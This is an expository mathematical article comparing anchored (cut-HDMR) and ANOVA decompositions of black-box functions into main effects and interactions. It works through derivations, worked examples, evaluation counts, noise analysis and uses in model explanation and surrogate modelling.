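# Anchored Decomposition of a Black-Box Function, Compared with the ANOVA Decomposition

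## Writing a function as main effects and interactions

The anchored decomposition and the ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition both write a function of many inputs as a sum of simpler functions. Each sum contains a constant, one part for each input on its own, and one part for each group of inputs acting together. Statisticians and numerical analysts developed these decompositions to study estimators, integrals and large computer models, and machine-learning researchers now use them to explain a trained model's predictions. They differ in how they leave out an input. The anchored decomposition fixes the input at one chosen value, the anchor, while the ANOVA decomposition averages over the values it could take.

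Both decompositions apply to black-box functions, which a user can evaluate at any allowed input without inspecting how they work. Owen (2016), in *Sobol' Indices*, gives examples such as the lift and drag of an aircraft wing or the projections of a climate model. These usually have no formula, only code, which is often slow. A trained model is also a black box. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, consider decisions such as refusing someone a loan. The model is then a function $f$ that takes $d$ facts about the applicant and returns a number, and the applicant wants to know which facts mattered.

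### From a table of yields to a sum over subsets

The vocabulary comes from agriculture. Owen cites a 1923 study by Fisher and MacKenzie of how potato varieties respond to manure, and illustrates the method with invented yields, in kilograms, for three fertilizers and four varieties:

| | Variety 1 | Variety 2 | Variety 3 | Variety 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fertilizer 1 | 109.0 | 110.9 | 94.2 | 125.9 |
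| Fertilizer 2 | 104.9 | 113.4 | 110.1 | 138.0 |
| Fertilizer 3 | 151.8 | 160.9 | 111.9 | 145.0 |

The average of all twelve yields is 123.0. Plots with fertilizer 3 average 19.4 more than that, and plots with variety 2 average 5.4 more. These two numbers are main effects. If fertilizer and variety simply added up, fertilizer 3 on variety 2 would yield 147.8. The table has 160.9, and the surplus of 13.1 is the interaction:

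$$160.9 = 123.0 + 19.4 + 5.4 + 13.1.$$

A function of $d$ inputs has the same structure with more pieces. Write $1{:}d$ for the set of input numbers $\{1,\dots,d\}$, $u$ for any subset of it, $|u|$ for the number of inputs in $u$, and $-u$ for the inputs outside $u$. The symbol $x_u$ stands for the coordinates of $x$ that belong to $u$. The general additive form is

$$f(x) = \sum_{u \subseteq 1:d} f_u(x),$$

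where the term $f_u$ may depend on $x$ only through $x_u$. With three inputs this comes to

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2) + f_{13}(x_1,x_3) + f_{23}(x_2,x_3) + f_{123}(x_1,x_2,x_3).$$

The term for the empty set, $f_\varnothing$, is a constant. A term for a single input is a main effect, and a term for two or more inputs is an interaction. The order of a term is the number of inputs in its set, so $f_{13}$ has order 2. Each term is a function. For example, $f_1$ is a curve over the possible values of $x_1$, and its value at a particular $x$ is a single number in the units of the output.

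An interaction can be important even when the main effects of its inputs are small. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, considers a model whose inputs include the amounts of two chemical elements. If the separate effects of the two amounts are much smaller than their joint effect, the output probably depends mainly on compounds containing both elements. Ranking the inputs by main effects alone would miss this joint effect.

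There are $2^d$ terms because each input is either in $u$ or not. Ten inputs give 1,024 terms, and thirty give more than a billion, though only 30 of those are main effects and 435 are interactions between pairs. Computing and reading every term is therefore seldom practical, so the decomposition's practical value depends on how much of $f$ the low-order terms capture.

For two points $x$ and $z$, the point that Owen writes as $x_u{:}z_{-u}$ takes the coordinates in $u$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. With four inputs, for example, let $x = (1, 2, 3, 4)$, $z = (5, 6, 7, 8)$ and $u = \{1,3\}$. Then $x_u{:}z_{-u} = (1, 6, 3, 8)$, where the second and fourth coordinates come from $z$. When $z$ is the anchor, written $c$, the point $x_u{:}c_{-u}$ is a hybrid of the case under study and the anchor. The same construction appears elsewhere under other names, such as the "mixed input" between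 a baseline and a counterfactual in *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), a method for explaining the difference between two inputs.

### Why the sum needs a rule

The general form leaves the terms wide open. Take $f(x) = 2x_1$, as a function of two inputs. The natural reading is a single main effect and nothing else. But

$$2x_1 = (x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2),$$

and nothing in the general form stops one from filing $x_1$ and $-x_2$ as the two main effects and $x_1 + x_2$ as the interaction. The terms still add up to $f$ everywhere, and each still depends only on its own inputs. Yet $x_2$, which $f$ ignores, now has a main effect and takes part in an interaction. Rewritings of this kind are endless, since one can add any function of $x_1$ to the interaction and subtract it again from the main effect.

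A rule for removing inputs determines the terms. Removing $x_j$ turns $f$ into a function that no longer depends on $x_j$. The constant is what remains after removing every input. The main effect of $x_1$ is what remains after removing every input except $x_1$, minus the constant. The interaction of a group of inputs is what remains after removing every input outside the group, minus the constant and the terms for all smaller subgroups.

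*On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) treats the general case, with one rule for removing each of the $d$ inputs. Each rule must be a projection, so removing an input a second time changes nothing, and the rules must commute, so the order of removal doesn't matter. The paper derives an explicit formula for all $2^d$ terms from any such set of rules. Fixing an input at a chosen value satisfies both conditions, and so does averaging it out independently of the others, so the anchored and ANOVA decompositions are both special cases.

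They also proved that every decomposition of this family is minimal. If $f$ can be written as a sum in which no term depends on all the inputs in a certain group, then the decomposition's terms for that group and for every larger group containing it are zero. The spurious effects of $x_2$ above therefore cannot arise. Fixing $x_1$ at a value $c_1$ splits $2x_1$ into the constant $2c_1$ and the main effect $2(x_1 - c_1)$. Averaging over values spread evenly between 0 and 1 splits it into the constant 1 and the main effect $2x_1 - 1$. Neither decomposition has a term for $x_2$, and both main effects have slope 2, so they differ only in where they equal zero. For functions with interactions, the two decompositions differ in more than the location of the zero.

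Conversely, every valid additive decomposition corresponds to some way of removing inputs, as Gevaert and Saeys (2024) prove in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. Choosing a decomposition therefore means choosing a removal rule, even if the person choosing doesn't think of it that way.

### Fixing an input or averaging it out

The potato table shows what the choice does to the numbers. Take fertilizer 1 on variety 1 as the anchor, with its yield of 109.0, and look again at fertilizer 3 on variety 2. Changing only the fertilizer raises the yield to 151.8, a gain of 42.8. Changing only the variety raises it to 110.9, a gain of 1.9. Changing both gives 160.9, which is 7.2 more than the two gains explain:

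$$160.9 = 109.0 + 42.8 + 1.9 + 7.2.$$

This is the same cell as before with four different terms. Fixing used four cells of the table, where averaging used all twelve.

Part of the difference comes from the starting point, which is 109.0 instead of 123.0, but part of it remains when both rules are used to compare the same two fertilizers. With the variety fixed, the advantage of fertilizer 3 over fertilizer 1 is 42.8 on variety 1, 50.0 on variety 2, 17.7 on variety 3 and 19.1 on variety 4. Averaged over the varieties, it is 32.4, which is not close to the advantage on any of them. The average also weights every variety equally, which would not suit a farmer who plants mostly variety 3. Both rules require a choice that has to be justified, either of a point to fix or of a distribution to average over.

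A person explaining a single prediction might want either decomposition. The anchored one suits a prediction that has an obvious case to compare with. If a model has refused someone a loan, for example, the baseline could be the same applicant last year or an applicant whom the model accepted. Mase and colleagues describe this kind of explanation as finding the variables that best account for the gap between $f$ at the target and $f$ at the baseline. It requires no probability distribution and no assumption that the inputs are independent, only that $f$ has a value at every hybrid point. In some problems, the natural anchor is a default value for each input. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) recommends the anchored form for functions with a very large or infinite number of inputs, of which any evaluation can move only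 finitely many away from their defaults.

Averaging makes more sense when no single comparison stands out. The applicant may want to know how the application differs from applications in general, and an explanation based on a comparison with one arbitrary stranger would be hard to justify. But averaging requires more computation. *A gentle introduction to approximating high-dimensional integrals with lattice rules* (2026) calls the ANOVA decomposition generally impractical to compute, since it takes many integrals in up to $d$ dimensions, whereas the anchored terms come straight from function values. This difficulty applies to computing the terms themselves. Analysts often want only the variances of the terms, and Sobol' had already found a random-sampling method for estimating these that needs only values of $f$.

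Both rules can produce unrealistic hybrid points. Mase and colleagues point out that mixing two patients' records can produce one whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic, or a person born after graduating. A model has seen few or no such inputs in training, so there is little reason to trust its output on them. Averaging has the same problem if it draws the removed inputs independently of those kept, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) note in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. One can instead draw the removed inputs from their distribution conditional on those kept, but then the effect of one input includes effects of others correlated with it. The two kinds of averaging give the same result when the inputs are independent.

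Some existing explanation methods replace inputs with values from a single baseline, and others average over a distribution. Gevaert and Saeys place occlusion, which blanks out part of an image and records the change in the output, in the first group. They place KernelSHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory, in the second.

### History and names

Wassily Hoeffding published the averaging form in 1948, in a paper on U-statistics, a family of estimators that includes the sample moments and several rank correlations. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hoeffding decomposition* traces the name to that paper. Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition independently in a 1969 book on numerical integration. Owen describes Hoeffding's route as analysis, since he broke $f$ into pieces, one for each subset of inputs. He describes the route Sobol' took as synthesis,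 since Sobol' expanded $f$ in a basis of simple step-like functions and then grouped the parts belonging to each subset. Sobol' called the result a decomposition into summands of different dimensions, and the label ANOVA came later. The 1969 book also contains the anchored decomposition, which Mase and colleagues trace back at least that far.

Chemists arrived at the anchored form with a different aim, to replace a computationally demanding simulation with a faster substitute. Rabitz and Aliş (1999), in *General foundations of high-dimensional model representations* (HDMR), compared two versions, ANOVA-HDMR and cut-HDMR, and presented the cut version as more efficient to compute. They argued that in most well-defined physical systems only fairly low-order terms have much effect on the output, and reported tests on several systems in which the lowest few orders were often enough. Aliş and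 Rabitz (2001), in *Efficient implementation of high dimensional model representations*, used the same assumption to argue that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of inputs. These claims concern physical systems and may not hold for a trained classifier.

The word "cut" refers to slicing the function. *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025) describes the terms as defined on lines, planes and hyperplanes through one chosen point, so computing them means evaluating the function on those slices. Engineers still use this version to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. *Scalable Global Solution Techniques for High-Dimensional Models in Dynare* (2025) adopts it for large economic models because it needs only direct function evaluations.

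Later papers used other names for the anchored decomposition. The name "finite differences HDMR" dates from Sobol' (2003), *Theorems and examples on high dimensional model representation*, which studied low-order approximations built only from values of $f$. Rahman (2013), in *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions*, called it the referential dimensional decomposition. *On ANOVA expansions and strategies for choosing the anchor point* called it an anchored ANOVA expansion, which is confusing because its terms do not average to zero.

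Machine learning researchers were the last to take up functional decomposition. *GRANITE* (2026), a framework for finding where different explanations agree, notes that the method has a long history in statistics and is getting more attention as a way to interpret models. Fumagalli and colleagues sort a wide range of explanation methods by the decomposition behind each, and call the anchored one "baseline fANOVA". *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) keeps the older name and uses the anchored terms to separate what each of two causes explains from what only their interaction explains. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) instead averages over a reference distribution, and warns that different distributions give different decompositions, each with its own interpretation.

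| Name of the anchored form | Name of the fixed point | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchored decomposition | Anchor | Mase and colleagues; numerical integration |
| Cut-HDMR | Cut point | Chemistry and engineering, after Rabitz and Aliş |
| Finite differences HDMR | | Sensitivity analysis, after Sobol' |
| Referential dimensional decomposition | Reference point | Rahman |
| Anchored ANOVA expansion | Anchor point | *On ANOVA expansions and strategies for choosing the anchor point* |
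| Baseline fANOVA | Baseline | Fumagalli and colleagues |

"Anchor" is the least ambiguous name for the point. Fumagalli and colleagues also use "baseline" for the constant term $f_\varnothing$, and "reference point" is easy to confuse with the reference distribution over which ANOVA averages.

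## How the anchored terms are computed

The anchored decomposition needs one point, the anchor $c = (c_1,\dots,c_d)$, and one operation, which replaces an input by its anchor value. Write $P_j$ for this operation on input $j$. It turns $f$ into the function

$$(P_j f)(x) = f(x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},\,c_j,\,x_{j+1},\dots,x_d),$$

which no longer depends on $x_j$. These operations are commuting projections: repeating one changes nothing, and their order doesn't matter. They are also linear, so each acts on a sum of functions by acting on every summand, and $P_j$ doesn't change a function that ignores $x_j$. The general results below use only these properties, which averaging over $x_j$ has too.

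Let $I$ be the operation that changes nothing. Then $(I - P_j)f$ is the change in the output when $x_j$ moves from its anchor value to its actual value and the other inputs stay where they are. Since $I = P_j + (I - P_j)$ for every input,

$$f = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \bigl(P_j + (I - P_j)\bigr) f.$$

Multiplying out the brackets means picking either $P_j$ or $I - P_j$ from each. There are $2^d$ ways to pick, one for each set $u$ of inputs that get $I - P_j$. The result is $f = \sum_u f_u$ with

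$$f_u = \prod_{j \in u} (I - P_j) \prod_{j \notin u} P_j \, f.$$

The second product puts every input outside $u$ at its anchor value, so $f_u$ depends only on $x_u$. With two inputs, the four terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
f_\varnothing &= f(c_1,c_2),\\
f_1(x_1) &= f(x_1,c_2) - f(c_1,c_2),\\
f_2(x_2) &= f(c_1,x_2) - f(c_1,c_2),\\
f_{12}(x_1,x_2) &= f(x_1,x_2) - f(x_1,c_2) - f(c_1,x_2) + f(c_1,c_2).
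\end{aligned}$$

### Two more ways to write a term

The interaction $f_{12}$ is a sum of function values with alternating signs, and the same holds for every term. Multiply out the first product as well. Picking $-P_j$ for some of the inputs in $u$ sends those inputs to the anchor too, with one minus sign for each. A smaller set $v$ of inputs keeps its values from $x$, so

$$f_u(x) = \sum_{v \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u|-|v|}\, f(x_v{:}c_{-v}).$$

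Each term is therefore a signed sum of outputs at hybrid points. For three inputs it has eight parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_{123}(x) ={}& f(x_1,x_2,x_3) - f(x_1,x_2,c_3) - f(x_1,c_2,x_3) - f(c_1,x_2,x_3)\\
&+ f(x_1,c_2,c_3) + f(c_1,x_2,c_3) + f(c_1,c_2,x_3) - f(c_1,c_2,c_3).
\end{aligned}$$

Kuo and colleagues describe their general formula for the terms as new even for the anchored case.

Mase and colleagues define the terms by a recursion instead, starting from the constant and working up:

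$$f_\varnothing = f(c), \qquad f_u(x) = f(x_u{:}c_{-u}) - \sum_{v \subsetneq u} f_v(x).$$

The recursion follows from a property that Rieger and Wendland (2024), in *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension*, call annihilation: $f_u(x) = 0$ whenever $x_j = c_j$ for some $j$ in $u$. This holds because setting $x_j$ to $c_j$ means applying $P_j$, and $P_j(I - P_j) = P_j - P_j = 0$. For instance, if a loan applicant and the baseline applicant have the same income, every term that involves income is zero. When $x$ and $c$ differ in only $m$ of the $d$ inputs, at most $2^m$ terms can be nonzero, which reduces the computation needed.

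Now evaluate the whole sum at the hybrid point $x_u{:}c_{-u}$. Any term whose set contains an input outside $u$ vanishes, and the others keep their values, so

$$f(x_u{:}c_{-u}) = \sum_{v \subseteq u} f_v(x).$$

Moving $f_u$ to one side gives the recursion. The product of operators, the alternating sum and the recursion therefore all define the same terms.

### Only one decomposition vanishes at the anchor

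The last identity also proves uniqueness. Suppose that $f = \sum_u g_u$ is any decomposition in which $g_u$ depends only on $x_u$ and vanishes whenever one of its inputs equals its anchor value. Evaluating this sum at $x_u{:}c_{-u}$ gives

$$f(x_u{:}c_{-u}) = \sum_{v \subseteq u} g_v(x)$$

for the same reason as before. Taking $u = \varnothing$ gives $g_\varnothing = f(c) = f_\varnothing$. If $g_v = f_v$ for every set $v$ smaller than $u$, then $g_u$ and $f_u$ both equal $f(x_u{:}c_{-u})$ minus the same smaller terms, so they are equal too. By induction on the size of $u$, the two decompositions are the same.

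One can therefore find the anchored terms by any method, including guessing, provided they add up to $f$ and each term is zero whenever any of its variables equals its anchor value. The decomposition $2x_1 = (x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2)$ fails the second condition because the proposed interaction term $x_1 + x_2$ is not zero for every $x_2$ when $x_1 = c_1$.

### An example with two anchors

For $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ on the unit square, with the anchor at $(0,0)$, we can read the terms directly from the formula. The constant is 0, the main effects are $x_1$ and $2x_2$, and the interaction is $4x_1x_2$.

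With the anchor at $(1,1)$, the constant is $f(1,1) = 7$. Along the line $x_2 = 1$, the function is $f(x_1,1) = 5x_1 + 2$, and subtracting 7 gives the main effect $5(x_1 - 1)$. Along $x_1 = 1$, it is $f(1,x_2) = 6x_2 + 1$, so the other main effect is $6(x_2 - 1)$. Subtracting these three terms from $f$ leaves $4x_1x_2 - 4x_1 - 4x_2 + 4$, or $4(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$.

| Term | Anchor $(0,0)$ | Anchor $(1,1)$ | Any anchor $(c_1,c_2)$ |
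| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | $0$ | $7$ | $c_1 + 2c_2 + 4c_1c_2$ |
| Main effect of $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $5(x_1-1)$ | $(1+4c_2)(x_1-c_1)$ |
| Main effect of $x_2$ | $2x_2$ | $6(x_2-1)$ | $(2+4c_1)(x_2-c_2)$ |
| Interaction | $4x_1x_2$ | $4(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$ | $4(x_1-c_1)(x_2-c_2)$ |

At the centre of the square, where $f = 2.5$, the first anchor gives $0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1$ and the second gives $7 - 2.5 - 3 + 1$.

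The slope of the main effect of $x_1$ is $1 + 4c_2$, so it depends on the anchor value of the other input. A main effect describes what $x_1$ does along a single line through the anchor. Because of the interaction, the function is steeper in $x_1$ where $x_2$ is larger, and moving the anchor moves the line. In algebraic terms,

$$4x_1x_2 = 4 + 4(x_1-1) + 4(x_2-1) + 4(x_1-1)(x_2-1),$$

so what was purely an interaction from $(0,0)$ also adds 4 to each slope when seen from $(1,1)$. In general, moving the anchor passes parts of higher-order terms down to lower-order ones. If $f$ had no interactions, the slopes would be the same everywhere and only the constants would shift.

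Changing the anchor can reverse which input looks more important. The slope for $x_2$ is twice the slope for $x_1$ when the anchor is $(0,0)$, but moving the anchor to $(0,1)$ gives slopes of 5 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$.

Swapping the point and the anchor also changes the main effects. Explaining $(1,1)$ against the anchor $(0,0)$ gives main effects of 1 and 2 and an interaction of 4, which add up to the rise of 7. Explaining $(0,0)$ against the anchor $(1,1)$ gives main effects of $-5$ and $-6$ and an interaction of 4, which add up to the fall of 7. The main effects differ in size as well as sign because each input moves while the other is held at 0 in the first case and at 1 in the second.

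### What the function has to allow

Computing the anchored terms does not require a probability distribution, so $f$ need not have a finite mean square. It need not be continuous either. The inputs can be non-numeric, like the fertilizers and potato varieties in the yield table, because the only operation on an input is replacing one value with another.

The one requirement is that $f$ has a value at every hybrid point. A rectangular domain, where each input's range doesn't depend on the other inputs, always satisfies this. For other domains, it can depend on the anchor. For example, if $f$ is defined only on the triangle where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are at least 0 and add up to at most 1, the anchor $(0,0)$ works because setting an input to 0 keeps the point in the triangle. The anchor $(0.5, 0.5)$ doesn't work, because $x = (0.9, 0)$ gives the hybrid point $(0.9, 0.5)$, which is outside the triangle.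 If the inputs are shares that must add up to 1, no anchor works unless the inputs are redefined, because changing a single share changes the sum.

A trained model usually does return a number at every hybrid point, even an unrealistic one.

### No unnecessary high-order terms

Changing the anchor can create or remove low-order terms, but by the minimality theorem of Kuo and colleagues it can't create an interaction of higher order than the function needs. The theorem has a short proof, which works for any projections with the properties listed above. Let $z$ be a group of inputs, and suppose that somebody has found a way to write

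$$f = \sum_{v} g_v,$$

in which no $g_v$ depends on all the inputs in $z$. Then $f_u = 0$ for $z$ and for every larger set $u$ that contains it.

To prove this, take such a $u$ and apply the operator that produces $f_u$ to each $g_v$. Since $g_v$ doesn't depend on all of $z$, there is an input $j$ in $z$ that it doesn't depend on, so $P_j g_v = g_v$ and $(I - P_j)g_v = 0$. This $j$ belongs to $u$, so $I - P_j$ is one of the factors in the operator. The factors commute, so we can apply this one first, and the rest then act on zero. The operator therefore maps every $g_v$ to zero and, by linearity, their sum as well, so $f_u = 0$.

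If $f$ can be written as a sum of functions of at most two inputs each, then for every choice of anchor, the anchored terms up to order two add up to exactly $f$, and all higher-order terms are zero. Nobody has to know such a representation in advance. Rieger and Wendland use this result to restrict their theory to anchored terms without losing generality. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* cites the same theorem for terms obtained by averaging.

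Minimality rules out only extra high-order terms, so the number of nonzero terms can still depend on the anchor. For example, the decomposition of $4x_1x_2$ has one nonzero term when anchored at $(0,0)$ and four when anchored at $(1,1)$.

The theorem also treats the choice of inputs as fixed. *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (Ba, Melnyk and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two sine waves that run diagonally across the plane, at right angles to each other. In the original coordinates, every decomposition of their sum includes an interaction. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the sum into two functions of one input each. Ba and colleagues search for such rotations using the first and second derivatives of $f$ at a number of points. However, the new inputs are mixtures of the old ones, so a rotation that reduces interactions may also make the inputs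 harder to interpret.

### Terms as integrals of mixed derivatives

For smooth functions there is another formula for the terms, which shows what an interaction measures. The main effect of $x_1$ is the difference between $f$ at two ends of a line segment, so it is the integral of the slope along that segment:

$$f_1(x_1) = \int_{c_1}^{x_1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(t_1, c_2,\dots,c_d)\,dt_1.$$

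Every $I - P_j$ is a difference of this kind. Applying the same step once for each input in $u$ gives

$$f_u(x) = \int_{c_u}^{x_u} \partial^u f(t_u{:}c_{-u})\,dt_u,$$

where $\partial^u f$ is the derivative of $f$ taken once with respect to each input in $u$. The integral runs over the box between $c_u$ and $x_u$, and its sign flips once for each input that lies below its anchor value. Ba and colleagues prove this form by induction, adding one input at a time, for functions whose mixed derivatives are continuous.

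In the running example, $\partial^{12} f = 4$ everywhere, so the interaction is 4 times the signed area of the rectangle between the anchor and $x$, which is $4(x_1-c_1)(x_2-c_2)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ alone is $1 + 4x_2$. Setting $x_2 = c_2$, as the formula requires, gives the slope $1 + 4c_2$.

If the mixed second derivative for a pair of inputs is zero everywhere, then $f$ is the sum of a function without the first input and a function without the second. By minimality, every term containing both inputs is then zero. Ba and colleagues represent this as a graph, with a line between two inputs if their mixed derivative is nonzero anywhere. A term can be nonzero only if a line joins every pair of its inputs. For example, if ten inputs form a chain in which only neighbours interact, at most 20 of the 1,024 terms can be nonzero: the constant, ten main effects and nine interactions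 between neighbours.

A weak mixed derivative also limits the larger terms. On the unit cube, Ba and colleagues show that if $u$ contains $v$, then

$$\max_x |f_u(x)| \le 2^{|u|-|v|} \max_x |\partial^v f(x)|.$$

The integral over the inputs in $v$ is at most the largest absolute value of the derivative, because each side of the box has length at most 1. Each further input requires taking a difference between two values, which at most doubles the bound. So if the mixed derivative of a pair never exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, no three-input term containing that pair exceeds 0.02 in absolute value. The doubling makes the bound weak for sets much larger than $v$.

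These results require smoothness, which many trained models lack. A decision tree, for example, has steps. Let $f$ be 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both above one half, and 0 otherwise. Its mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, because $f$ changes only at the step. The derivative formula therefore doesn't apply, but with the anchor at $(0,0)$, the alternating sum still gives the correct interaction at $(1,1)$, which is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$.

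### How many evaluations it takes

A term of order $k$ at a given $x$ needs $2^k$ evaluations of $f$: two for a main effect, four for a pair, eight for a group of three. Computing many terms together costs much less than this suggests, because they share hybrid points. Each set $u$ adds only one new point, $x_u{:}c_{-u}$, to those that its subsets already use. All terms up to order $k$ therefore take

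$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{d}{j}$$

evaluations. For 20 inputs this gives:

| Terms | Evaluations for $d = 20$ |
| --- | --- |
| Constant and main effects | 21 |
| Up to order 2 | 211 |
| Up to order 3 | 1,351 |
| All | 1,048,576 |

The 211 evaluations are one at the anchor, 20 with one input moved and 190 with two inputs moved. Subtracting the sum of the computed terms from $f(x)$, which takes one more evaluation, gives the total of all the omitted terms but doesn't show which groups of inputs contribute to it. With 1,000 inputs, the terms up to order two take 500,501 evaluations.

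The algorithm first stores the output at each hybrid point under its set of moved inputs. It then goes through the inputs one at a time and, for every set containing the current input, subtracts from that set's entry the entry for the same set without the input. The pass for input $j$ applies $I - P_j$, and after the last pass the entries are the terms. Computing all the terms of a function with 20 inputs takes about ten million subtractions, which take a computer well under a second, so nearly all the computing time goes to evaluating $f$.

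Some evaluations may also take more computation than others. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* mentions models in which an evaluation takes more computation as more inputs leave their anchor values. Low-order terms then take even less computation, because they require changing only a few inputs.

Someone who wants only the truncated sum, and not the separate terms, can get it directly from the function values. Adding up the alternating sums for all sets of size at most $k$, and collecting what multiplies each hybrid point, gives for $k < d$

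$$\sum_{|u| \le k} f_u(x) = \sum_{|v| \le k} (-1)^{k-|v|} \binom{d-|v|-1}{k-|v|}\, f(x_v{:}c_{-v}).$$

The coefficients come from counting the sets $u$ of size at most $k$ that contain $v$, with alternating signs:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-|v|} (-1)^j \binom{d-|v|}{j} = (-1)^{k-|v|}\binom{d-|v|-1}{k-|v|}.$$

For $k = 1$ the formula adds the $d$ outputs with one input moved and subtracts $d - 1$ times the output at the anchor. For $k = 2$ and $d = 20$, the 190 outputs with two inputs moved have weight 1, the 20 outputs with one input moved have weight $-18$, and the output at the anchor has weight 171. These weights add up to 1 because the truncated sum of a constant function equals that constant.

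### Noise grows with the order

The formulas so far assume that $f$ returns the same exact number every time. Simulations that use random draws don't, and neither do laboratory measurements, to which *General foundations of high‐dimensional model representations* also applies the method. Suppose that each evaluation carries independent noise with variance $s^2$. A term of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ evaluations, each with weight $1$ or $-1$. Variances of independent errors add up regardless of sign, so the variance of the term is

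$$2^k s^2.$$

The standard deviation is $2s$ for a pair and reaches $32s$ at order ten. Averaging repeated evaluations reduces it, but bringing it back to $s$ for an order-$k$ term takes $2^k$ repeats at each of $2^k$ points, or $4^k$ evaluations. That is 16 evaluations for a pair and more than a million at order ten. High-order terms are also often small, so noise can easily hide them or produce ones that aren't there.

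The truncated sum can be noisier than any of its terms, because all the terms share the same evaluation at the anchor and its error builds up. In the case with 20 inputs and $k = 2$, the variance is

$$(190 \cdot 1^2 + 20 \cdot 18^2 + 171^2)\,s^2 = 35{,}911\,s^2,$$

so the standard deviation is about $190s$. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the single evaluation at the anchor, so that is the one to repeat. Using the average of 100 evaluations there lowers the standard deviation to about $83s$, for only 99 extra evaluations.

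### Tables in place of an expensive model

The counts above are for one point $x$, and each new $x$ requires new evaluations. If a simulation takes hours to run and a user needs its output at thousands of points, the user can instead compute the low-order terms in advance, as functions, and use their sum in place of the simulation. Chemists developed cut-HDMR for this purpose.

The main effects require values of $f$ along $d$ lines through the anchor, one parallel to each axis. The pair interactions require values on planes through the anchor, one parallel to each pair of axes. The user picks $K$ values for each input, including the anchor value, runs the simulation at the resulting points on these lines and planes, and stores the outputs in tables. For a new $x$, the stand-in interpolates within each table and combines the results without running the simulation again.

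Baran (2014), in *Multivariate Function Approximation Using Sparse Grids and High Dimensional Model Representation*, counts the stored values for tables up to order $k$ as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{d}{j}(K-1)^j.$$

The factor is $K - 1$ because points with an input at its anchor value already belong to a smaller table. With 20 inputs and 11 values each, a decomposition of order two takes 19,201 simulation runs, while a full grid would take $11^{20}$, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$. But the runs have to lie on the chosen lines and planes, so existing runs at scattered points are of little use.

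On those lines and planes, the sum up to order two equals $f$, apart from interpolation error, because every omitted term vanishes there. Baran compares the method with a Taylor expansion around the anchor, which is also most reliable near that point. A Taylor expansion drops terms of high degree, while cut-HDMR drops terms that involve many inputs. Each anchored term gathers all the Taylor terms that involve exactly its inputs. With the anchor at $(0,\dots,0)$, $x_1^{10}$ is therefore a main effect, which a first-order table can capture, while $x_1x_2x_3$ needs a third-order table despite its much lower degree.

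Baran compared cut-HDMR with sparse grids, which cover the whole space with a carefully thinned-out set of points, and published results for four functions of four inputs. One function could not be written as a sum of functions of one or two inputs. The error of cut-HDMR on it levelled off at about 0.11 however many values the tables held, while sparse grids reached much lower errors. First-order cut-HDMR was the most accurate method for a sum of twentieth powers of single inputs, and second-order cut-HDMR was the most accurate for products of tenth powers once the tables were fine enough. Two kinds of sparse grid did better on a slowly varying sum of two-input functions, even though cut-HDMR omitted no terms. Baran concluded that sparse grids are the better default, and that cut-HDMR suits functions that change quickly and are sums of functions of one or two inputs.

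Four inputs is a small case, though, and the advantage of sparse grids shrinks as inputs are added. According to *Scalable Global Solution Techniques for High-Dimensional Models in Dynare*, they work well for fewer than about 20 inputs and can require too much computation beyond that. The paper uses a sparse grid for each low-order piece of a cut-HDMR. It applies this combination to economic models in which the unknown function describes how people and firms respond to the state of the economy. The solver starts from a guess, solves a system of equations at many points to improve it, fits a new stand-in to the results, and repeats until the function stops changing. In one test model, each country adds two inputs, productivity and capital. Eftekhari and Scheidegger had used the same combination in 2022 for models with up to 300 continuous inputs.

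With 300 inputs, there are 44,850 second-order terms alone, so the method also needs a way to skip terms. In the Dynare paper, the program computes the integral of each term and compares it with the total from lower orders. If the integral is too small, the program drops that term and every higher-order term that contains the same inputs. It stops adding orders when the next one barely changes the integrals.

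This shortcut saves a lot of work, but minimality doesn't justify it. With the anchor at $(0,0,0)$, the function $x_1x_2x_3$ has no main effects or pair interactions, so the program would drop the pairs and never compute the three-way term, which is the only nonzero one. Each pair term depends on the mixed derivative only on the plane through the anchor, and there the derivative is zero because the third input is zero. To rule out every larger term, the mixed derivative would have to be zero everywhere. The program can also wrongly drop a term whose large positive and negative values nearly cancel in the integral. Comparing $f$ with the stand-in's predictions at a few extra points away from the lines and planes would catch both kinds of mistake.

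## How the ANOVA terms differ

The ANOVA decomposition uses the same construction as the anchored one, except that it averages over an input where the anchored decomposition fixes it. Suppose for now that the inputs are independent random variables $X_1,\dots,X_d$ with known distributions, and let

$$(A_j f)(x) = E\bigl[f(x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},\,X_j,\,x_{j+1},\dots,x_d)\bigr].$$

Like the $P_j$, these operations are linear commuting projections, so the same formula gives the terms:

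$$f_u = \prod_{j\in u}(I-A_j)\prod_{j\notin u}A_j\,f.$$

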